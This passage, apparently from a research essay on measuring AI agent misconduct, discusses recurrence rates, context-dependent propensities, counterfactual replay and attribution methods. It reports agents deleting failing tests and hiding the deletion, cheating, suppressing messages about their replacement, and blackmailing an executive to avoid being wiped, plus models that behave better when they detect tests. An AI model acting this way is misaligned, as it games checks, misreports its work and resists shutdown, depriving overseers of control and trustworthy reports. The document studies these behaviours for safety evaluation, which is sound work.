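The distinction affects which remedy to use. If a check catches misbehaviour and restarts the task, the uniform agent misbehaves three times in a row in 2.7 per cent of situations, and the patchy agent in 30 per cent. Someone who can describe the situations in which the patchy agent misbehaves can prevent the problem by keeping it out of them, but this is impossible with the uniform agent. A single average rate, or a single proportion of the kind Manley and Wasserman propose, is the same for both agents.

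### A real pair of agents

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, provide a pair nearly as well matched. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to an application. The agent talks to a simulated user and works on a mock company database. A run passes only if the database ends in exactly the right state and, for 30 of the tasks, the final message also meets set requirements. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every task, resetting the database to the same state each time. They measured success, but the same arithmetic applies to misconduct.

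| Model | Single runs passed | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 54 | 415 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same overall pass rate, but Astra got the same result all 20 times on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only a fifth. If Astra had a 58.3 per cent chance of passing on each attempt at any task, there would be practically no chance of it passing even one task all 20 times.

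The standard errors that Li and colleagues report let us estimate how much of the variance comes from differences between tasks. For Astra, the standard error of the overall rate is 2.03 percentage points. Squaring this and multiplying by 507 gives the variance of the observed task rates, about 0.209, out of a total of 0.243. After subtracting the sampling noise, differences between tasks account for about 85 per cent of Astra's variance. The same calculation gives a little under half for Kimi-K3. Astra is therefore much closer to the patchy agent. A company using Astra would gain little from repeating a failed task but a lot from finding out which tasks it fails. Repetition would help far more with Kimi-K3, provided the failures could be detected.

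An agent that passes a task 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of passing it 20 times in a row, so some of the 231 tasks probably have true pass rates below 100 per cent. Some of the variation within tasks also comes from outside the model, because the simulated user's wording varied between runs and Li and colleagues count system errors as failures. However, all the agents faced the same simulated user, so this is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between Astra and Kimi-K3.

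An agent's consistency can also depend on the type of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks, which were labelled "go", "divert" or "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks than on "stop" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. GLM-5.3-Flash also failed every attempt at the 18 "divert" tasks. This is good evidence of a real weakness on that type of task, but it does not show that the agent is equally consistent on other types.

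### The same dispute in personality psychology

Psychologists long argued about whether people have stable traits. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed studies that had measured the same people in different situations. A person's honesty or sociability in one situation only weakly predicted it in another, with correlations seldom above about 0.3. Mischel concluded that broad traits predict behaviour much less well than most people suppose.

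Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that the studies had compared single acts, which contain a lot of chance. When he averaged people's behaviour over many days, the averages became far more stable. A standard formula in psychometrics, the Spearman–Brown formula, shows why. If single observations have a correlation of r with one another, then the averages of two separate sets of k observations have a correlation of

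k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

With r = 0.3 and k = 10, this is 0.81. Mischel's low correlations and Epstein's high ones are therefore compatible. We can predict the average of the next ten acts fairly well from the average of the last ten, even though we can predict little about the next act from a single one.

But it matters what one averages over. Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that averaging over repeated occasions showed people to be consistent over time in the same kind of situation, but that their consistency between different situations remained low. The first kind of consistency is repeatability and the second is breadth. A thousand rollouts from s₇ would give an extremely stable average but would not show how the agent behaves in neighbouring states.

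William Fleeson (2001) had people report several times a day how they were behaving. Each person's behaviour varied widely, from talkative at some hours to withdrawn at others. Yet the distribution of a person's behaviour, its average in particular, was highly stable from week to week. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of momentary states. An agent's recurrence rates over a range of start states form this kind of distribution. Reporting their spread along with their average would distinguish an agent whose rates are similar across start states from one whose rates vary widely.

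Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, found something similar in AI agents. They gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, three times each. A judge model labelled every run on 23 aspects of working style, including whether the agent asks the user questions and whether it states its assumptions. The resulting profiles still distinguished the models when built from separate sets of tasks. In an earlier test with eight models, two runs of the same model on a task agreed on only slightly more labels than runs by two different models, a difference of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. But as in Epstein's studies, many weak signals added up to a strong one. A simple classifier that used all the labels could tell which of two models had produced a run 92 per cent of the time, on tasks it had not seen.

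Some of these habits also persisted when models were trained or instructed to behave differently. Training a model on another model's runs changed only part of its profile, and instructions to adopt a particular behaviour easily shifted some aspects but barely affected others. Similarity between models from the same developer was less consistent. The GPT-5.6 models had an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical profiles, but the three Claude models averaged 0.77, below the 0.80 average for all pairs of models. A finding about one model may therefore not hold for another from the same developer. Asking the models about their own habits would not have helped much either, because their answers matched what they most often did on only about half of the aspects.

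These are all harmless habits that show up in nearly every run. Rare misconduct gives far fewer occurrences to average, so its breadth is much harder to establish.

### How the rate moves with the situation

Järviniemi and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, studied misconduct directly by building 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that selects workplace messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter can misclassify a security alert about AI. They varied 12 features of the situation independently and at random, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

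Six of the features count as strategic because they affect whether misconduct would serve a goal the model might have. Examples are an explicit goal in the instructions, a conflict between that goal and what the humans want, a threat to replace the model, and human review of its actions. The other six count as non-strategic and include the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions not to do anything humans would disapprove of.

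For each feature they estimated how much it changes the odds of misconduct, which are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The statistical model is

log(odds) = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where b is a baseline for each model and environment, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of the value that feature i takes. Odds are useful here because baselines differ so much. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent and one from 33 to 50 per cent both roughly double the odds, although one is a change of 1 percentage point and the other of 17.

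UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that having a goal and facing a conflict each raised the odds by a factor of roughly 1.5. Where either feature had a clear effect for a particular model in a particular environment, it was an increase in 92 per cent of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of a general tendency rather than a quirk of individual models or environments. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but the 92 per cent excludes cases with no clear effect.

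Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the behaviour overall, and the strategic share was between 30 and 70 per cent for most models. UK AISI calls the exact split somewhat arbitrary because a different choice of features could have changed it. More capable models were no more strategic in this sense, though there was some evidence that conflicts affected them more.

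Several results bear on robustness. The name of the tag in which the model was told to put its reasoning made very little difference. Irrelevant material in the environment increased misconduct in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's. An evaluator who tested s₇ only in a nearly empty project could therefore get a rate that is too low for one developer's model and too high for another's.

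Whether the misconduct could succeed made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that consequences did not strongly drive the models, but they note that their cues about success were subtler than those about conflicts.

The study also shows that a tendency can be well established while the right description of it is still uncertain. In one environment, an assistant is asked to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as misconduct. The Claude 4.5 models practically never failed to send it unless the situation included a goal conflict. But the transcripts show that when they didn't send it, they had often asked the user for clarification first. These results fit both "disposed to obstruct when its goals conflict with the user's" and "disposed to check before acting in a dispute". The two descriptions predict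 different behaviour when the model cannot ask.

For this reason Järviniemi and colleagues prefer changes in rates to the rates themselves. A low rate of interference with shutdown could mean that a model has little tendency to preserve itself, or that it seldom interferes with any procedure that people have set up. Comparing how often it interferes when this could save it and when it could not would help to separate the two. (Changing one element of a recorded run to explain that particular run is a different use of the same idea.)

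### Measuring the propensity itself

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, go further and try to estimate the tendency behind the rates. They object that a single summary rate depends on the mixture of situations in the benchmark, which is the reference class problem again. Their alternative gives each system a position θ on a scale for some propensity, such as risk aversion, and gives each task a band of positions, from l to u, that allow success. The probability of success is

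P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The first σ falls towards zero when the system has too little of the propensity for the task, and the second falls towards zero when it has too much. The constants a and A depend on the width of the band, and make P equal to 1 in the middle of the band and about one half at each end.

One task used by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The $30 option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. The researchers put the band for this task at −3 to 1. With their formula and a basic slope of 1, a system with θ = 2 would choose correctly about 17 per cent of the time. The same system would always succeed on a different task with a band from −1 to 5.

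So one fixed propensity can produce very different rates in different situations. This model predicts that a stable trait's rates will vary between states in line with the bands. An agent with a 30 per cent rate in every situation would fit the model badly.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested it on six families of models and four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to answer questions without knowing enough. Their estimates of θ from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, which is the kind of evidence that a claim about breadth needs. Combining propensities with measures of capability gave better predictions than either alone. But the researchers had used prompts to push the models towards one end of each scale or the other. The results therefore show that the method can detect an induced tendency and that the tendency carries over to new tasks. They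 are weaker evidence that models have such stable tendencies without prompting.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the material to 28 propensities, including agreeableness, need for power and Machiavellianism, with more than 8,000 tasks. The bands are the weak point. One language model wrote each task for a particular band, and a second estimated the band from the finished task. The intended and estimated bands matched exactly on 30.5 per cent of tasks, and to within one level at both ends on 83.2 per cent. Nobody has yet used the full set to estimate any system's propensities.

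### Does context select the behaviour?

One could object that this dependence on context is evidence against models having dispositions at all. A language model has learned to continue many kinds of text by many kinds of writer, and the context determines which pattern it produces. In the secret-number task, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated in about 80 per cent of runs when its early reasoning took one course and in almost none when it took another. On this view, the early reasoning selected the pattern that followed, and the model has no fixed trait that would make it "really" a cheat or not.

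The obvious reply is that most dispositions are conditional. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and nobody concludes that its solubility isn't fixed. Mischel himself came to a similar view. In 1995, he and Yuichi Shoda proposed that a person has a stable pattern of "if … then" relations. One child might be aggressive when adults give warnings, and another when other children approach. For an agent, the pattern would be the whole function p(s), which includes how context affects the agent's behaviour.

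Any behaviour fits some conditional disposition if the condition can be as narrow as one likes. Suppose an agent deleted the test in state s₇ but would not do so in any other state. It would be true that the agent is "disposed to delete tests in s₇", but this would only help predict further rollouts from s₇.

A conditional disposition is informative only if someone can state its condition without listing the cases and use it to predict new ones. The developer might suspect that the agent deletes tests after two failed repairs when the instruction mentions only passing the suite. To check, the developer could collect 40 new projects that meet this condition and 40 that differ from it only in the instruction, and run five rollouts on each project. If deletion rates are high in nearly all of the first group and low in nearly all of the second, the condition predicts the behaviour well. If they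 are high in only half of the first group, with no apparent pattern, the behaviour also depends on something in the context that the developer has not yet identified.

By this standard, the objection is partly right about current models. The working habits that Song and colleagues measured are broad enough to count as traits in the ordinary sense, and the effect of goal conflicts is consistent enough to count as a conditional trait. The evidence so far is weaker for Kimi K2 Thinking's cheating. The model cheated more often in runs that began with more reasoning about the rules and the grading, but this is only a correlation. Until someone uses such reasoning to predict the cheating rate after new openings, it is safer to report the rates and their start states than to call the model disposed to cheat.

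### When the model detects the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Philosophers would call the test a mask, because it stops the model from showing a tendency it still has. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it treats the artificial scenario as a story and plays the villain.

Repeated sampling does not correct for an agent behaving differently when a situation looks like a test. Every rollout from a restored state contains the same clues that the state is artificial, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity or a company with only four emails on its server. More rollouts would narrow the interval around the rate of the behaviour in situations that look like tests, but that rate may be far from the rate in real use.

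Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* argues that a scheming model, meaning one that deliberately tries to subvert safety measures, might look as clean in tests as an honest one. It could hold back unless its context contained material that would be very hard to fake, such as a long record of genuine work at an AI company. Even if it could not tell tests from real use, it could misbehave on a small, arbitrary selection of inputs, which tests would probably miss and heavy use would eventually include. Redwood Research therefore expects clean results to perhaps double the odds that a model is innocent rather than scheming, and doubts that they could raise those odds tenfold. It is more optimistic about finding strong evidence of scheming, because a model caught taking a series of carefully chosen harmful actions would be hard to explain innocently.

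The argument is about models that plan to deceive, and it is weaker for the deleted test, which a simple tendency to take shortcuts would be enough to explain. But a model can respond to signs of an evaluation even if it is not scheming. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the Claude 4.5 models often mentioned in their reasoning, unprompted, that they might be in an evaluation. Goal conflicts made both these remarks and misconduct more common. Some of the measured effect of a conflict on misconduct could therefore come from the suspicion it aroused, and the effect might be different in a real conflict.

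The rate may also depend on how easily the model can detect a test, which an evaluator can vary like any other condition. The developer could sample from real, interrupted sessions as well as invented ones, and add realistic detail to the invented ones in stages. If the rate of deletion stays the same as the scenarios become more realistic, detection probably isn't responsible for it. If the rate rises with realism, the true rate may be higher than the one measured in the most realistic scenario anyone has built. This check can reveal the effect of clues that the evaluator knows how to remove, but a model may also respond to clues that nobody has noticed.

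## Counterfactual replay: changing one thing and running again

Suppose the agent deletes the test and hides the deletion in 95 per cent of rollouts from s₇. The developer still doesn't know whether the wording of the instruction, the two failed repairs or something else led to the deletion. Counterfactual replay tests such explanations. The developer restores the run, changes one element, lets the agent continue many times, and compares the rate of B with the rate in unchanged continuations. If the developer adds a line to the instruction allowing the agent to leave a test failing, the rate of B might fall from 95 to 20 per cent. With 100 rollouts in each condition, the 95 per cent interval for the fall would be about 66 to 84 percentage points, so the wording would clearly matter in that state.

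### Five kinds of change

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's tool for this purpose, treats a run as a structural causal model, in which a fixed mechanism produces each variable from earlier variables and chance. The variables are the agent's states and actions, the tool results and an outcome score y between 0 and 1. For the deleted test, y is 1 if the run shows B and 0 otherwise. An intervention, written do(·), sets one variable directly and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, so the agent makes every later decision afresh.

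The tool offers five interventions. Because the agent samples its actions, the tool runs K continuations after each intervention and estimates how much the intervention changes the probability of the bad outcome relative to the observed run.

| Intervention | What it changes | Example in the deleted-test run |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Draws one action again from the same policy | Let the agent decide again at step 7 |
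| Action | Forces a particular action | Make the agent ask the developer at step 7 |
| Observation | Replaces a tool result | Give the agent a clearer error message at step 6 |
| Context | Edits the history | Reword the instruction before step 7 |
| Policy | Changes the model from that step on | Let another model continue from s₇ |

Resampling changes only the random draw, and Shah calls it the null intervention. The rate of B after resampling step k is p(sₖ), the recurrence rate from that state. In a run that ended in B, the measured effect of step k is therefore 1 − p(sₖ), which is 5 percentage points at step 7.

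The other four interventions can create a state that the agent would never meet. If the developer removes the two failed repairs from the history but leaves the edited function on disk, the agent will find changes that nobody seems to have made. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that such an experiment measures the effect of what the agent is shown, given the current state of the world. To measure the total effect of the failed repairs, the developer would have to restore the files as well, or start from before the first repair.

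A good intervention changes only the factor named in the explanation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues moved wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Since the words stayed the same, the difference must come from where they appeared.

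### Redrawing a step also redraws what follows

Suppose an agent lists the project's files, then decides whether to delete a failing test, then writes a report. It deletes the test 30 per cent of the time, whatever the listing shows, and its report never mentions a deletion. In a recorded run that ended with an unreported deletion, resampling the decision lowers the rate of that outcome from 100 to 30 per cent. Resampling the listing lowers it by the same amount, because the agent has to make the decision again. The listing therefore looks as important as the decision, although it has no influence on the outcome.

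Shah blames the point of commitment, which the tool identifies as the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. In the example, redrawing the report has no effect, so the rule correctly picks the decision.

However, the step that the rule selects depends on the number of rollouts. Suppose that in the deleted-test run, redrawing the final report (step 9) leads the agent to disclose the deletion 1 per cent of the time. Shah's tool calculates the interval for the effect by bootstrapping, which means resampling the observed outcomes many times. In the simplest version, the 95 per cent interval excludes zero only if at least four rollouts avoid B. With 20 rollouts from each step, about one from step 7 would avoid B, and the rule would nearly always select an earlier step. With 100, about five from step 7 would avoid B, and the rule would usually select that step. With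 1,000, about ten of the redrawn reports would disclose the deletion, and the rule would select step 9. A developer who uses the rule should therefore decide in advance how large an effect has to be to count.

Another approach measures how much each recorded step raised the rate, p(sₖ₊₁) − p(sₖ). In the three-step example this gives 0 for the listing, 70 points for the decision and 0 for the report. These increases sum to 1 − p(s₁), so they do not count any part of the rise twice. For the deleted test, though, the largest increase comes from the opening about checking, which raises the rate from 12 to 80 per cent. The two methods give different results because this one finds where B became likely and the other finds the last chance to avoid it. The developer needs the first to work out what leads the agent to B, and the second to place a final check.

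Neither method isolates the direct effect of a single step. Shah notes that doing so would require using the same random draws for the later steps in both versions of the run, which is difficult once their text differs.

### When two steps fail together, or either one is enough

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. Shah tested such a case with a synthetic model. The published total of 0.91 implies that each step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The failure is certain if both steps keep their recorded bad actions, happens 30 per cent of the time if only one is redrawn, and happens 9 per cent of the time if both are.

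The amount of blame each step gets depends on whether the other step is held at its bad action or redrawn. If the other step is held, redrawing one step lowers the rate by 70 points, from 100% to 30%. The effects of the two steps then total 140 points, although together they raised the rate by only 91. If the other step is redrawn, holding one step at its bad action raises the rate by 21 points, from 9% to 30%, and the two effects total only 42.

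The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each step's added effect over all the orders in which one could fix the steps at their recorded actions. Here there are two orders, so each step gets (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The shares always sum to the total effect. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one, which sum to 0.909.

The exact calculation covers every set of steps, which means 512 sets for a run of nine steps and more than 10¹⁸ for one of 60. The program therefore samples random orders of the steps. It also uses fresh rollouts each time a set comes up, because reusing the old ones would make the results look more precise than they are. In real runs, part of the blame would also be calculated from runs that make no sense. For example, if the agent repairs the function when step 3 is redrawn, keeping step 7 at its recorded action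 would force it to delete a test that now passes.

Shah validated both methods only on synthetic models with known answers. One had three steps with the pivotal decision in the middle, and the point-of-commitment rule found it. These tests show that the calculations work when the assumptions hold, but not that the tool would find the right step in a real agent's run.

Redundancy causes the opposite problem. When either of two elements is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one at a time changes little, so neither appears to matter. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) planted messages supporting a forbidden action, such as switching off backups, in simulated conversations between agents. With two interchangeable messages, the deciding agent took the forbidden action in 99 per cent of cases. Removing the single most necessary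 message lowered the rate to 81 per cent, while removing the set of messages that Chidichimo's method selected lowered it to 7 per cent. With three, removing the most necessary message made no difference, but removing the selected set lowered the rate to 10 per cent.

The developer could easily make this mistake with the deleted test. The instruction to make the suite pass and the two failed repairs might each be enough to provoke the deletion. Changing only one of them would then leave the rate near 95 per cent, and the developer might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

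### Which sentences lead to blackmail

The same method works within a single piece of reasoning. Macar and colleagues applied it to a well-known test scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that the chief technology officer, Kyle, will wipe it at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning often contains declarations that seem to state the motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

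Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models, including DeepSeek-R1, and resampled each trace 100 times from every sentence. A judge model sorted the results into six outcomes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the outcomes when the sentence was present with the outcomes when something different in meaning took its place. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

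D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is 0 if the two distributions P and Q are the same and grows as they diverge.

When a sentence is removed, the model often writes the same thing a little later, which hides the effect of the removal. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea again each time it came back. They define an idea's resilience as the number of removals needed to stop it from coming back. They then measured the sentence's importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returned.

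Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four removals. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With a blackmail rate of 50%, this would correspond to a shift of roughly 2 to 4 percentage points if only that rate changed. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about the affair, mattered more. On the simpler measure, all the kinds of sentence had been about equally important.

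This is good evidence that the declarations did little to cause the blackmail. It is much weaker evidence about the threat of being wiped, because the prompt in every rollout still contained the emails announcing it. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. The planning sentences had a greater effect, but this does not explain why the model made the plan.

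### Sentences the model would not have written

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting sentences of their own. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences the model itself produced. They tried to discourage blackmail or whistleblowing by inserting doubts, ethical concerns or alternatives at influential points in the reasoning. Some inserted sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For the comparison, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the same point and chose one with the intended meaning.

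The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had almost no effect on the final decision, while the model's own sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail scenario, 65 per cent of handwritten sentences and 67 per cent of the model's own sentences changed the plan in the surrounding text, although the handwritten ones were about twice as likely to have no effect there (25 against 11 per cent). After many of the handwritten edits, the model apparently changed its plan briefly and then returned to the original.

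A weak effect from an invented sentence is therefore poor evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter, because the model may be treating the sentence as foreign text, as in the experiments on inserted histories. Sampling the sentence from the model avoids this problem, but works only if the model sometimes produces such a sentence unprompted. If the agent never expresses doubt at s₇ about deleting the test, the developer has no model-generated doubt to insert.

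Sometimes no single sentence in a reasoning trace is responsible for the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and selected 40 reasoning traces that gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of each trace into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the copied part got longer, and the rate usually rose gradually. It would be a mistake to search these traces for the one step that caused the error, because the hint had slightly biased many steps.

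Another of their experiments shows why correlation is a poor guide to causation. When a model was deciding whether to interview a job applicant, 99 per cent of the traces containing a sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection. But the sentence had very little effect on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it.

### Checking a diagnosis against labels

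It is quicker to have a person or another model read the transcript and identify the decisive step. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, tests this against human labels, and Shah puts the best accuracy at about 14 per cent. Later methods score higher. One of them, AgenTracer, replaces actions in failed runs with correct ones, checks whether the result changes, and uses the findings to train a small model to find mistakes.

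High accuracy on such benchmarks can be misleading. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step is correct 67 to 96 per cent of the time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites this as a finding about existing benchmarks, but the range comes from Naagarajan and Streif's own benchmark, SILENT-Bench, which contains runs by customer-service agents.

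The last-step rule does well because of how the runs are labelled. In most of the failures, the agent gives up while the task is still achievable, so no step made failure unavoidable. By convention, the label then goes to the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the database changes to find the decisive step, the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures had one, and on these the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind.

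### Why a repair needs a placebo

Canale and Soulis don't use labels. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, adjusts stock and answers customers. When the agent fails, a separate diagnosing model reads the run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restore the state before that step, carry out the replacement and run the original agent from there five times. The software discards or shortens free text in the replacement action, which prevents the diagnosing model from passing advice to the agent.

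The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. For every diagnosis there is therefore a placebo, in which the agent's own original action is replayed at the same step and the agent again continues five times. The score, called causal repair, is the difference:

causal repair = (success rate after the correction) − (success rate after the original action).

When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at random steps, the agent succeeded in 27.7 per cent of continuations without any correction, even though they had selected these 62 failures for being hard to recover from. From the first irreversible action, such as a refund, the agent had recovered only 3.5 per cent of the time. Many of the random steps probably came before that action, when the agent could still read a document it had overlooked in the recorded run. A diagnosis that picks an early step may therefore look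 successful just because it gives the agent another chance, so the placebo has to start from the same step as the correction.

The table shows five of the 13 diagnosing models. The placebo column is the difference between the two published figures.

| Diagnosing model | Success after correction | Success after placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 55.8% | 4.5% | 51.3 points |
| Kimi K3 | 53.5% | 5.1% | 48.4 points |
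| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 2.6% | 42.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.2% | 10.9% | 42.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48.7% | 11.6% | 37.1 points |

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranks ninth with the placebo and would rank fourth without it. Neither rank means much, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results do show that current models can often find a repair that works, and that the last step is usually the wrong place to make it. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene there, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

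In one run, the agent handled a claim for late deliveries but sent the customer an email that failed the check. Nine of the models corrected the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations, compared with one after the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five after the placebo. This comparison suggests that the correction was harmful, whereas the five failures alone would suggest only that it didn't help.

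Three Claude models chose step 34, where they had the agent look up an order. With two of these corrections, the agent succeeded three times out of five, compared with none after the placebo. So a repair can work at more than one step. Canale and Soulis say that an effective repair need not identify the root cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could work.

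Many of the corrections made the agent read something, and the placebo also doesn't rule out that a reminder to read could help even if the diagnosing model had misunderstood the failure. A second control, in which the agent rereads the main policy at the same step, would show how much of the score depends on a correct diagnosis.

GPT-6.1 Sol was also better at diagnosing a finished run than at catching a mistake in progress. Canale and Soulis had some of the models watch the runs as they unfolded, with one chance to replace an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success on the failing runs by 30.6 points this way, compared with 45.2 points when it could see the whole run and knew it had failed. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference.

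In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failures by teams of agents on web tasks. The same failure returned 68 per cent of the time when they ran a task again from the start, and 81 per cent when they restored the recorded run up to a chosen point and continued from there. A single targeted change repaired 20.2 per cent of the failures, while complete reruns, with or without feedback, repaired at most 6.9 per cent in up to three attempts. Some of this advantage may come from continuing at a favourable point in the run. Canale and Soulis note that earlier replay methods, including this one, do not subtract the effect of a placebo applied at the same step.

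*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) makes this problem worse by calling a step responsible if any of three proposed replacements turns failure into success. If an agent has a 27.7 per cent chance of recovering whenever it continues from a step, at least one of three useless replacements will appear to work 62 per cent of the time. The paper reports repairs to 42.7 per cent of 1,299 failed runs. However, on three of the four benchmarks, a model predicted the result of the repair instead of the agent carrying it out, so those repairs are not evidence of what the agent would have done.

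### Do attributions repeat?

An attribution is itself partly random, because the diagnosing model samples its answer and that answer is tested with a limited number of rollouts. Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose all 62 failures a second time. Its overall score fell only slightly, from 37.1 to 33.5 points, but it chose the same step in only 74 per cent of cases, and the score for an individual failure changed by 21 points on average. The benchmark therefore measures the model's general ability much more reliably than the model identifies the decisive step in any one run.

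People don't agree perfectly either. In the study by Luan and colleagues, three trained annotators independently chose the earliest point in each run where a change could help. All three chose the same point in 74 per cent of cases, and at least two agreed in 96 per cent.

Chidichimo tested whether a complete causal analysis is repeatable, using recorded games of Among Us, in which players try to identify and vote out impostors. The analysis looks for the information behind a player's vote by removing different combinations of the player's observations, earlier reasoning and memory, and sampling ten new votes from each version. A case is eligible if the available information supports the vote strongly enough. For eligible cases, the analysis selects the smallest removal that would undermine that support. It also describes how the pieces of information combine, for instance whether they are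 redundant or jointly necessary.

Chidichimo repeated this for 40 votes against innocent players, twice with ten samples per version and once with 20. The table gives the range of agreement over three comparisons. The last three rows include only votes eligible in both analyses compared.

| What the analyses had to agree on | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the vote was eligible | 80–88% |
| The kind of dependence | 49–56% |
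| The exact removal to make | 41–63% |
| The full set of supporting items | 28–40% |

Agreement on the kind of dependence is better than chance, which would give about 25 per cent if the four main kinds were as common as in the full set of eligible votes. But it is too low to rely on a single analysis. Ten votes give a rough estimate, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The analysis compares many such estimates with a fixed threshold, so a small change in the counts can change which combination it selects.

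Both analyses can also be right even if they partly disagree. If two remarks each led the player to suspect the same person, there may be several equally good ways to weaken the suspicion. Chidichimo found that different selections could pass the same test on the stored samples, although not all of them were retested with fresh votes.

The removals selected in the main analysis did make players less likely to repeat their mistakes on fresh samples. Over 130 eligible votes, players repeated the original mistaken vote 89 per cent of the time with all their information and 39 per cent of the time after the selected removal. Removing the same number of items at random lowered the rate only to 75 per cent. As with the placebo, this comparison separates the effect of choosing the right items from the effect of removing anything at all. So the analysis can find an effective change even when it cannot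 reliably identify which items were responsible.

The developer could check an explanation of the deleted test in the same way. If one analysis identifies the wording of the instruction as the cause, the developer should repeat the whole analysis with new rollouts, including the search for candidate causes, and see whether the result is the same. Retesting only the wording would show whether changing it works, but not whether a repeat of the analysis would lead to the same result.

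## How recurrence and causal attribution come apart

Suppose the developer's instruction includes a line saying that the developer will check only the test suite's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The agent deletes the test and hides the deletion in 12 per cent of rollouts from s₁ with this line and in 2 per cent without it. The line makes hidden deletions more common, but the recorded deletion might have happened without it.

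### What each quantity attributes

Let x be the instruction with the line, x′ the instruction without it, and u all the random draws in one run, both the model's and the environment's. The instruction and the draws together determine the run. B(x, u) is 1 if that run shows B and 0 if it does not.

| Quantity | Definition | What it attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence rate | P(B\|s) | A tendency to the system in state s |
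| Effect of an intervention | P(B\|s) − P(B\|s, do(x′)) | A change in the rate to a factor |
| Single-run counterfactual | Whether B(x′, u) = 0, given that B(x, u) = 1 | The outcome of one run to an event in that run |

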